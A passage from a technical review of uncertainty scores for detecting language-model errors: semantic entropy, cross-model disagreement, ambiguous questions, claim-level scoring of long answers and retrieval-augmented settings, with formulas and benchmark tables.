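Semantic entropy goes from nearly the best method to the worst on consistent errors. Its average falls below 0.5, as the formula predicts. When every error is unanimous, the ceiling is $g/2$, which is below 0.5 because some right answers come with disagreement and look less certain than the mistakes. The other methods also do worse on these errors, but they stay above chance. A model's hidden states evidently contain some trace of the errors, although finding it requires a probe trained with correctness labels. Tan and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, so it did not simply memorise the test questions.

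An answer that stays the same across repeated samples might still change if someone rewords the question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) calls an error *persistent* if the model repeats it whatever the prompt. In its example, Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version make the same mistake on a set of medical questions, but only the tuned version makes it consistently. An ordinary benchmark records the same error for both, although the harms differ. The unstable answer hides the model's uncertainty behind confident wording, while the stable one spreads misinformation.

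### Do the scores measure reliability?

Two position papers from 2026 object to treating these scores as measures of reliability. Hoche and colleagues make this objection in a working paper from May, *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*. The encoder they presented later that year fits this view, because it measures disagreement better but they do not claim that it recognises a mistake that every sample shares.

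*Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main methods are all forms of clustering, which can show how well separated some groups are but not whether any group is correct. Semantic entropy forms clusters explicitly, while the eigenvalue score estimates the number of clusters without assigning answers to them. The paper extends the argument to P(True), where a model rates its own answer, citing a plot of Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states in which answers with high and low P(True) form separate groups. This is weak support because the model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so some separation is to be expected.

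Chen, Da and colleagues also compared which questions different methods rate as most uncertain, again with Qwen2.5-32B, on a set of science questions. Semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score shared about 24% of their selections in the top 10% of questions, compared with 10% by chance, and 42% in the top 30%, compared with 30% by chance. The paper takes this as a sign that the scores do not measure one well-defined quantity, but that seems at odds with its claim that the methods all do the same thing. Many tied scores could also produce a low overlap, because the choice among tied questions would be arbitrary.

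Their central conclusion doesn't depend on the clustering argument. The model that always answers "Canberra" and the one that always answers "Sydney" get the same score from any formula based on agreement, whether or not the formula clusters the answers.

Chen, Da and colleagues propose several changes:

- Researchers should report how many errors a detector catches when it may flag only a tiny share of right answers, such as 0.1%. A pure agreement score can catch at most $1 - f$ of them, because flagging a unanimous error means flagging every unanimous right answer too. Measuring this takes large datasets, since one false alarm among 400 right answers is already 0.25%.
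- They should average AUROC over a range of settings, such as temperatures, instead of reporting the best one.
- They should test scores through *conformal prediction*, which uses labelled questions to build sets of candidate answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. A score that trusts repeated mistakes needs larger sets to reach the same probability.
- Developers should train models to state how confident they are, and check individual claims against outside evidence.

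Defenders of these scores usually argue that they should measure a model's confidence, and that confidence in a false answer is a fault in the model. Chen, Da and colleagues reply that a score does not protect users by accurately measuring confidence in a false answer. They add that researchers already treat the scores as signs of correctness when they compute AUROC against correctness labels.

Farquhar and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, claimed to detect only confabulations, which are arbitrary by definition, and Tan and colleagues note that Farquhar's team acknowledged the problem of consistent errors. Missing those errors is therefore not a failure at the method's stated task. The published AUROCs already reflect the misses, because the benchmarks include consistent errors and count them against the detector. The danger is that users may take a low score on a consistent error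 as a sign of truth, and asking the model again only makes the mistake look more convincing.

### Comparing answers from different models

A second model may not share the first one's mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, test this idea using only the models' text. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the answers of the tested model and $q^{(i)}_1, \dots, q^{(i)}_n$ those of model $i$ in an ensemble of $m$ models. With a similarity function $s$, they compute

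$$AU = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad TU = 1 - \frac{1}{mn^2}\sum_{i,k,j} s(r_k, q^{(i)}_j), \qquad EU = TU - AU.$$

Hamidieh and colleagues call these *aleatoric*, *total* and *epistemic* uncertainty. $AU$ is the degree score, Deg, which measures how much the model's answers disagree with each other. $TU$ is the average disagreement between the model's answers and the ensemble's. They describe $TU$ as the sum of the other two, but $AU$ cancels out of that sum, leaving only the disagreement with the ensemble.

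Suppose the tested model always answers "Sydney", while three of four other models always answer "Canberra" and the fourth always answers "Sydney". With an ideal similarity function, $AU$ is 0 and $TU$ is 0.75. If the tested model always answers "Canberra" instead, $TU$ is 0.25. $TU$ separates the two cases only because most of the other models are right.

$EU$ is harder to interpret on its own, because it can be negative. If the tested model answers "Canberra" three times and "Sydney" twice, and the other models always answer "Canberra", $AU$ is 0.48, $TU$ is 0.40 and $EU$ is −0.08.

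The experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Hamidieh and colleagues tested each in turn against the full group, itself included, so part of $TU$ still reflects self-agreement. They took 100 questions from each of ten datasets and compared answers using a general sentence encoder. To keep the cost equal, they computed $AU$ from ten answers by one model and $TU$ from two answers by each of the five. The AUROCs, averaged over the five models, were:

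| Dataset | Wrong answers per model | Disagreement with itself ($AU$) | Disagreement with the ensemble ($TU$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29–42 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA | 3–7 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Natural Questions | 40–63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 35–50 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 20–35 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The gain on HotpotQA is the most convincing because it is large and each model made at least 29 errors. The gain on CoQA is nearly as large, but each model made only a handful of errors. The gain of 0.13 on German–English translation is also based on few errors, three to nine per model. Across the nine datasets other than summarisation, $TU$ beat $AU$ in 39 of 45 combinations of model and dataset, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

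The method also helped with larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude, detection was still not much better than chance.

Hamidieh and colleagues checked whether the gains came from consistent errors by looking at the 5% of answers with the lowest $AU$. Among these, wrong answers had clearly higher $EU$ than right ones. This counts against an earlier rule that consults a second model only when the first model's answers disagree moderately. The rule saves computation, but it skips questions on which the first model repeats the same mistake.

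### When different models share an error

Comparing answers from different models doesn't catch an error they all make. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. That is encouraging, but Llama is five times larger and presumably answered many of those questions correctly. Two models of similar ability might share more errors.

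TruthfulQA gives some idea of the harder case, because its questions invite common misconceptions, which different models can pick up from similar training text. The average gain in AUROC there was only about 0.02. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, which makes right answers look like disagreement. Shared misconceptions could also keep the gain small, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The researchers acknowledge that models with similar training data can make the score too low.

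Hamidieh and colleagues found smaller gains overall when they replaced the other vendors' models in the ensemble with copies of the tested model that had random noise added to their weights.

Comparison with weaker models can also make error detection worse for a strong model if those models disagree with its right answers. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and its AUROC there fell from 0.73 to 0.63 with the comparison. On TriviaQA, however, Qwen2.5-32B still benefited from comparison with models a quarter of its size.

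Tan and colleagues' version doesn't generate more answers. A second model reads the first model's answer once, and a probe on the second model's hidden states predicts whether the answer is wrong. The program then takes a weighted average of this prediction and one from a probe on the first model. For consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the AUROC was 0.825 with the probe on Qwen alone. Adding the second model's probe raised it to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

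With the largest Llama, however, the second probe alone reached 0.874, so the first model contributed very little. A developer who can run a much stronger model on every answer may do better to let that model answer the question. Adding the small second model gives a smaller gain but is more practical. Either version needs labelled answers for training and access to both models' hidden states.

### What "epistemic" and "aleatoric" mean here

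Hamidieh and colleagues' labels, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", can be confusing. When a model invents a different birthday in every sample because it doesn't know the right one, statisticians would normally call the uncertainty epistemic. Hamidieh and colleagues call it aleatoric because the disagreement occurs within one model. Their $EU$ measures whether the choice of model matters, so a high $EU$ does not prove that a model lacks knowledge.

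*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that dividing uncertainty into reducible and irreducible is too limited for systems that converse with users. For example, statisticians usually treat ambiguity as irreducible, but a chat system can often remove it by asking the user what they meant.

*Why Don't You Know?* separates three causes of uncertainty: the model lacks knowledge, the question has several right answers, or the question leaves out something needed to answer it. When the model lacks knowledge, a system should decline to answer or look up the fact. When there are several right answers, it should give any one of them without a warning. When the question leaves something out, it should ask for clarification.

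### When disagreement is a false alarm

To compare these causes fairly, the researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. GPT-5 drafted the questions and people checked every one. In each set, one question has a single right answer. Another has several and accepts any one of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third lacks essential context. For example, a question about which club first won three named football tournaments becomes one about "all three of those tournaments", without naming them.

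They tested 16 detection methods in four settings:

- **Single answer:** only questions with one right answer, so that errors come from missing knowledge.
- **Several answers:** only questions with more than one right answer. The model may still lack knowledge.
- **Ambiguity added:** the single-answer questions mixed with the ambiguous ones. Any definite answer to an ambiguous question counts as wrong.
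- **Combined:** all three types.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROCs of five scores were:

| Score | Single answer | Several answers | Ambiguity added | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.872 | 0.763 | 0.834 | 0.781 |
| EigV | 0.842 | 0.807 | 0.810 | 0.788 |
| Deg | 0.823 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.776 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 | 0.785 |
| Number of semantic sets | 0.780 | 0.802 | 0.747 | 0.747 |

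Semantic density estimates how much probability lies near one answer's meaning. It performs best when a question has one valid answer, but its performance drops by 0.109 when there are several, because the other valid answers take probability away from the one being rated. EigV performs best in the combined setting, but it beats semantic entropy by only 0.003, which is too small a difference to matter.

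The false alarms occur because the scores count different valid answers as disagreement. If a model is asked for an animal that lives in the desert and names five different desert animals in five samples, its discrete semantic entropy is 1.609, the same as for five contradictory guesses. A similarity function could avoid this only by treating all valid answers as equivalent, which would require knowing which answers are valid.

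Questions with several valid answers weaken these scores less for Llama 3.1 8B than for Llama 3.3 70B. For the larger model, moving from single-answer questions to these lowered the AUROC of semantic density from 0.882 to 0.608 and that of EigV from 0.869 to 0.606. The researchers suggest that a small model may know only one valid answer and repeat it, while a larger one knows several and varies between them. If so, a model's wider knowledge makes its right answers look less reliable. The study did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results for the number of semantic sets, whose AUROC rose slightly for the 8-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.822 to 0.591 for the larger one.

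### When agreement hides an ambiguous question

These scores can also miss unreliable answers to ambiguous questions. Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification on only 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, Qwen2.5 14B on 0.7%, and the other three models on none. The models tended to stick to one interpretation, which kept their uncertainty scores below those for ordinary wrong answers. The samples agree, as they do for a consistent error, but here the problem is that the question has no single answer without more context.

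Changing the threshold cannot solve both problems. A stricter threshold would catch more of the ambiguous questions but reject more correct answers to questions that have several correct answers, and a looser one would do the reverse.

The same weakness appears in newer models that reason before answering. The study tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 with black-box methods only. It also asked each model to state the probability that its answer was right. The prediction-rejection ratios, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random, were:

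| Score | GPT-5.4, single answer | GPT-5.4, combined | GPT-5.6, single answer | GPT-5.6, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigV | 0.729 | 0.369 | 0.506 | 0.277 |
| Deg | 0.690 | 0.317 | 0.623 | 0.182 |
| Stated confidence | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.478 | 0.422 |

On single-answer questions, EigV and Deg both beat the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence held up much better in the combined setting, probably because a model rating its own answer is given the question again and can detect that something is missing, whereas a similarity matrix contains only comparisons between answers. But stated confidence is not dependable across models. For GPT-4.1, its score fell from 0.855 on single-answer questions to 0.320 in the combined setting, below EigV's score on the GPT-5.4 questions and below semantic entropy's 0.375 for GPT-4.1.

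## Do the scores work beyond short factual answers?

Most of the results so far come from questions whose answer is a name, a date or a single sentence. People also ask language models for biographies, summaries and answers drawn from documents, which can contain one error in otherwise correct text. The scores generally do worse on these tasks, and on some of them counting the tokens in the output works better.

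### Why one similarity is not enough for a paragraph

Suppose two paragraphs about Canberra make ten claims each, agree on nine and give different founding years. An encoder or a word-overlap measure will score them as nearly identical, so the disagreement barely changes the result. Semantic entropy is instead too sensitive to differences. One extra detail breaks two-way entailment, so long answers tend to form separate clusters whether or not their claims conflict.

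Even a perfect measure of similarity between two whole answers would not show which claim is doubtful. Correctness also has to be labeled claim by claim, because a paragraph is rarely all right or all wrong. Many researchers therefore use *FactScore*, in which a language model splits an answer into short claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The answer's factuality score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.

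### Comparing one sentence at a time

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Luq*, split each answer into sentences and check every sentence against the other sampled answers. An NLI model estimates the probability $p_e$ that another answer entails the sentence and the probability $p_c$ that it contradicts it. The support for the sentence is

$$\frac{p_e}{p_e + p_c},$$

which leaves out the probability of "neutral". Averaging the support over all the sentences and all the other answers gives a confidence score for one answer. The uncertainty score, LUQ, is one minus the average confidence.

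For example, a model might write four short paragraphs about Canberra. Three correctly say that the city was founded in 1913, and the fourth says 1920. To score the sentence containing 1920, the program compares it with the other three paragraphs. If each comparison gives $p_e = 0.02$ and $p_c = 0.95$, the support is about 0.02.

Now suppose that only the first paragraph says that Canberra lies on the Molonglo River. The others neither confirm nor deny this, so the NLI model might give 0.96 to neutral, 0.03 to entailment and 0.01 to contradiction. The support would be 0.75, but it would be 0.25 if the last two values were swapped. LUQ can treat an omission more leniently than a contradiction, but its score for an omitted fact depends on these two small probabilities.

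Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ on biographies by six models. They measured the correlation between uncertainty and factuality, which should be close to −1. The averages over the six models were:

| Score | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|
| LUQ | −0.73 |
| SelfCheckNLI | −0.69 |
| Lexical similarity | −0.57 |
| EigV | −0.50 |
| Deg | −0.40 |
| Number of semantic sets | −0.23 |
| Ecc | −0.22 |

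The earlier method SelfCheckNLI also checks an answer sentence by sentence, so most of the improvement over EigV and Deg probably comes from splitting the text. Zhang and colleagues got even better results by splitting it into single claims.

LUQ was weakest on GPT-4, the most accurate of the six models, with a correlation of −0.60. GPT-4 declined to answer 13% of the questions, and its uncertainty scores for the rest were mostly low and close together. The correlation is also computed across whole biographies, so it doesn't test whether a score can find the false sentences within one. Models tend to know more about famous people, so a score could do well just by detecting obscure subjects.

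### Linking claims to paragraphs

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, score individual claims. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes five or ten paragraphs on the same topic.
2. A language model splits five of them into claims and merges claims that mean the same thing.
3. For every claim and every paragraph, the language model judges whether the paragraph supports the claim. If it does, the program draws an edge between them.
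4. The program scores each claim by its position in the resulting graph.

The simplest score is the share of paragraphs that support the claim. Jiang and colleagues propose *closeness centrality* instead, which also uses indirect links. If the graph has $N$ nodes and $d(v, u)$ is the number of edges on the shortest path from claim $v$ to node $u$, then in a connected graph

$$C(v) = \frac{N - 1}{\sum_u d(v, u)}.$$

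In the Canberra example, with five claims and four paragraphs, the scores are:

| Claim | Paragraphs that support it | Share | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| It was founded in 1913 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Walter Burley Griffin designed it | 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| It lies on the Molonglo River | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| It was founded in 1920 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

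The last two claims each appear in one paragraph, so they have the same share. The river claim gets a higher closeness score because paragraph 1 contains three claims that also appear in other paragraphs, while paragraph 4 contains only one. This assumes that well-supported claims tend to appear alongside other true ones. Jiang and colleagues found that false claims lie farther from other claims on average, but a paragraph full of well-known facts can still contain an invented claim.

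They tested claims about people from FactScore's biography set and about varied subjects from PopQA, a set of questions that covers many little-known topics. With ten paragraphs per subject, the AUROCs were:

| Model | Biographies, share | Biographies, closeness | PopQA, share | PopQA, closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.852 | 0.898 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4 | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.771 | 0.800 |
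| Llama 3 70B | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.756 | 0.784 |

Closeness centrality beat the plain share by 0.016 to 0.046. Its lead was larger with five paragraphs in all six cases, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from breaking ties, since a share of five paragraphs can take very few values. Betweenness and eigenvector centrality, two other measures of a node's position, did worse than the plain share.

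### Does the graph still help with newer models?

A later comparison found almost no benefit from the graph. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested five models on 500 biographies and on 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They compared the graph with a simpler score, the average probability that a sampled answer entails the claim. The AUROCs for single claims were:

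| Model | Biographies, entailment | Biographies, graph | Science and geography, entailment | Science and geography, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.671 | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.669 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.718 | 0.716 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.664 |

No gap exceeds 0.01. Each figure is the best of several variants, five for the graph and three for entailment, which gives the graph a slight advantage. The graph also requires more computation, because a language model must split every sampled answer into claims, and the merged set of claims is about three times as large as the set from one answer.

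The two studies may disagree because they scored different claims. Jiang and colleagues pooled claims from five paragraphs, four of them written at temperature 1, so their test included claims that appeared in only one sample. Bouchard and colleagues scored the claims in one original answer.

Plain entailment also beat LUQ's ratio in all ten combinations of model and dataset. This fits the river example, where the ratio is computed from two tiny probabilities. Sentence-level scores reached an AUROC of at most 0.716 and did worse than claim-level scores, because one sentence can mix true and false claims.

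Another approach turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and compares the answers. Farquhar and colleagues used it in their biography experiment, but Bouchard and colleagues found that it rarely exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. One claim in their data was that Katherine Ryan was an actor. The natural question, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", has several right answers because she is also a comedian and a writer, while a question that mentions acting reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger units containing several facts, which makes it easier to write a question with only one right answer.

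A system can use claim scores to edit an answer by removing the doubtful claims and having a language model rewrite the rest. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the less certain half of the claims raised the share of correct ones from 72% to about 90%. The edited biography is more accurate but has half the content, and some of the removed claims were true.

### Four kinds of unsupported answer

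Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores on four tasks. They use *hallucination* for output that lacks support from the evidence the model should rely on, which may be a document in the prompt or knowledge from its training. The tasks were:

- **RAGTruth:** the model summarises a text, answers questions from passages or describes structured data. People marked unsupported statements, and one such statement makes the whole answer count as an error.
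- **PreciseWikiQA:** short questions based on Wikipedia, answered from memory.
- **LongWiki:** long answers, also from memory. An answer is an error if a combined measure of the accuracy and number of its claims falls below 0.5.
- **NonExistentRefusal:** questions about invented things. The model is right if it rejects the premise and wrong if it plays along.

The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Methods based on repeated answers used ten samples at temperature 1. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models:

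| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Number of semantic sets | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Deg, entailment | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Deg, absence of contradiction | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Token count | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
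| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The agreement scores work on short factual questions, as earlier experiments would suggest, but most are near or below chance on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal. On both of those tasks, the number of tokens in the output is a better detector than any of the five agreement scores. Sequence probability, which needs only the probability of a single answer, beats semantic entropy on all four tasks. *Claim-conditioned probability* also needs only one answer. Among the most likely alternative tokens at each step, it measures how much probability goes to those that would preserve the meaning rather than contradict it.

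Token count works on RAGTruth because a longer answer has more chances to include an unsupported statement. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with at least one such statement rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, token count had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57, so it is little help in deciding which of two equally long summaries to distrust.

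The AUROCs below 0.5 on RAGTruth may be partly due to mixing tasks. If descriptions of structured data produce very similar samples and also contain many unsupported statements, they would lower the AUROC even if the score worked within each task. The samples also did not include the human-graded answers, which came with the dataset. Errors repeated across samples may also contribute.

On NonExistentRefusal, when a model rejects the premise in some samples and invents facts in others, it gets a high uncertainty score even if the graded answer is a correct refusal. These results are also less precise than you would expect from the number of questions, because the models accepted the false premise in 83% to 96% of cases.

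On LongWiki, Deg did better when it measured similarity by the absence of contradiction than by entailment. Lin and colleagues found the reverse for short answers. Long answers almost never entail each other in full, but an NLI model may still detect that two of them conflict. Agnimo and colleagues also report 0.65 for LUQ on this task, but the formula they give compares whole answers, so their result does not test splitting answers into sentences.

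The score that worked best on one task was a poor guide to which would work best on another. For a given model, the rankings of the scores on different tasks correlated at only about 0.1 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order). For a given task, the rankings for different models agreed better, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.71. Someone choosing a detector should therefore test it on the intended task, even if results for a similar model are available.

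### Summaries, mathematics and code

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with slightly newer models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models. The sampling methods compared five answers. The probe learned from correctness labels.

| Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckNLI | Perplexity | Probe |
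|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved text | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Perplexity, which needs only one answer, matches or beats semantic entropy on all five. SelfCheckNLI also compares samples and does much better than semantic entropy on all but code, so repeated sampling itself doesn't explain semantic entropy's weak results. Summaries are hard for every method in the table. Semantic nearest neighbor entropy did much better than semantic entropy on summaries in an earlier test, but that test used only one small model.

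The weakest results may be worse than they look. Many AUROCs in the main table are within 0.01 of 0.5, and some of those should fall below 0.5 by chance, but none in the table does. Li, Fang and colleagues may have reversed any score that tended to rate incorrect answers as more reliable than correct ones, which a user without labelled answers could not do.

### Answering from retrieved documents

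In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out five rules, or *axioms*, for how uncertainty should change when the model receives a document. They assume the document is accurate and does not contradict itself.

| Axiom | The model's answer | The document | Uncertainty should |
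|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Stays the same | Supports it | Fall |
| Negatively consistent | Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise |
| Positively changed | Changes | Contradicts the old answer, supports the new one | Fall |
| Negatively changed | Changes | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Rise |
| Neutrally consistent | Stays the same | Is irrelevant | Stay about the same |

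In their example, the question is what Manchester United's stadium is called. If the model answers "Wembley Stadium" both before and after reading that the stadium is Old Trafford, its uncertainty should rise.

The study tested semantic entropy, Deg, EigV, Ecc and three scores based on token probabilities, using Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. On average, all seven fell, as they should, when the document led to a correct answer. They should have risen when the model ended up with a wrong answer, but they usually fell then too. On PopQA with keyword search, for example, Llama 2's Deg score fell from 0.29 to 0.10 when the model kept a wrong answer, and from 0.32 to 0.13 when it abandoned a right one. No score satisfied the axiom about irrelevant documents on all three datasets.

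Adding a document can make the samples agree more even when the document is irrelevant. On PopQA, an irrelevant document lowered Mistral's average Deg from 0.48 to 0.05, almost as far as a relevant one did (0.03). Llama 2's average fell from 0.52 to 0.32. But on questions where Llama 2 kept its answer, Deg rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.31, so the fall in its average must come from questions where the irrelevant document changed the answer.

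These failures are unsurprising, because an agreement score compares answers only with each other, not with the document. It can satisfy the second axiom only if the contradiction makes the model's answers vary more. The two axioms about changed answers are also very demanding. Soudani and colleagues derive them from the premise that any false answer should have higher uncertainty than any true one, a standard only a perfect detector would meet.

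Their correction multiplies the uncertainty score $U$ by a factor that depends on the document. In the best version it is

$$U_{\text{corrected}} = (1.2 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,R_1 - 0.9\,R_2)\,U,$$

where $E$ is the similarity of the answers with and without the document, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how well the document supports the old and the new answer. MiniCheck, a model trained to check statements against a text, supplies both measures. If the model says "Wembley Stadium" both times, the factor is 1.15, and if it says "Old Trafford" both times, it is 0.20. An EigV of 1.1 then becomes 1.27 for the wrong answer and 0.22 for the right one.

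With Llama 2, the correction raised EigV's AUROC from 0.639 to 0.736 on Natural Questions, from 0.700 to 0.783 on TriviaQA and from 0.624 to 0.722 on PopQA. It puts almost all the weight on whether the document supports the final answer, so it is mainly a fact-check. The main comparison does not include MiniCheck alone, so it is unclear how much the agreement score still contributes. Even after correction, EigV satisfied the second axiom for only 24% of the relevant Natural Questions examples, up from 13%.

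Multiplication also has no effect on a score of zero. If every sample is "Wembley Stadium", discrete semantic entropy is zero and stays zero whatever the document contains. EigV avoids this because its minimum is 1.

### Which models does the evidence cover?

The broadest comparisons use small open models. Soudani and colleagues test models with 7 billion parameters, Agnimo and colleagues test models with 7 to 13 billion, and OpenHalDet's main results cover four models with 3 to 14 billion. One practical reason is that many of the competing methods need token probabilities or hidden states. Another is that RAGTruth's human labels apply only to answers from a fixed set of older models. But poor results for Llama 2 on RAGTruth do not show how the same scores would perform on a current commercial system.

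The tests on stronger models are narrower. Bouchard and colleagues' long-answer experiments include Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Why Don't You Know?* tested the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 only on short questions. All of these models had newer successors by late 2026. Stronger models may be harder to check if consistent errors make up more of their mistakes, and LUQ's weaker result on GPT-4 fits this possibility. Bouchard and colleagues' results are less clear, because GPT-4o made the fewest errors of their five models on both datasets, but its errors were the hardest to detect in biographies and among the easiest in science and geography.
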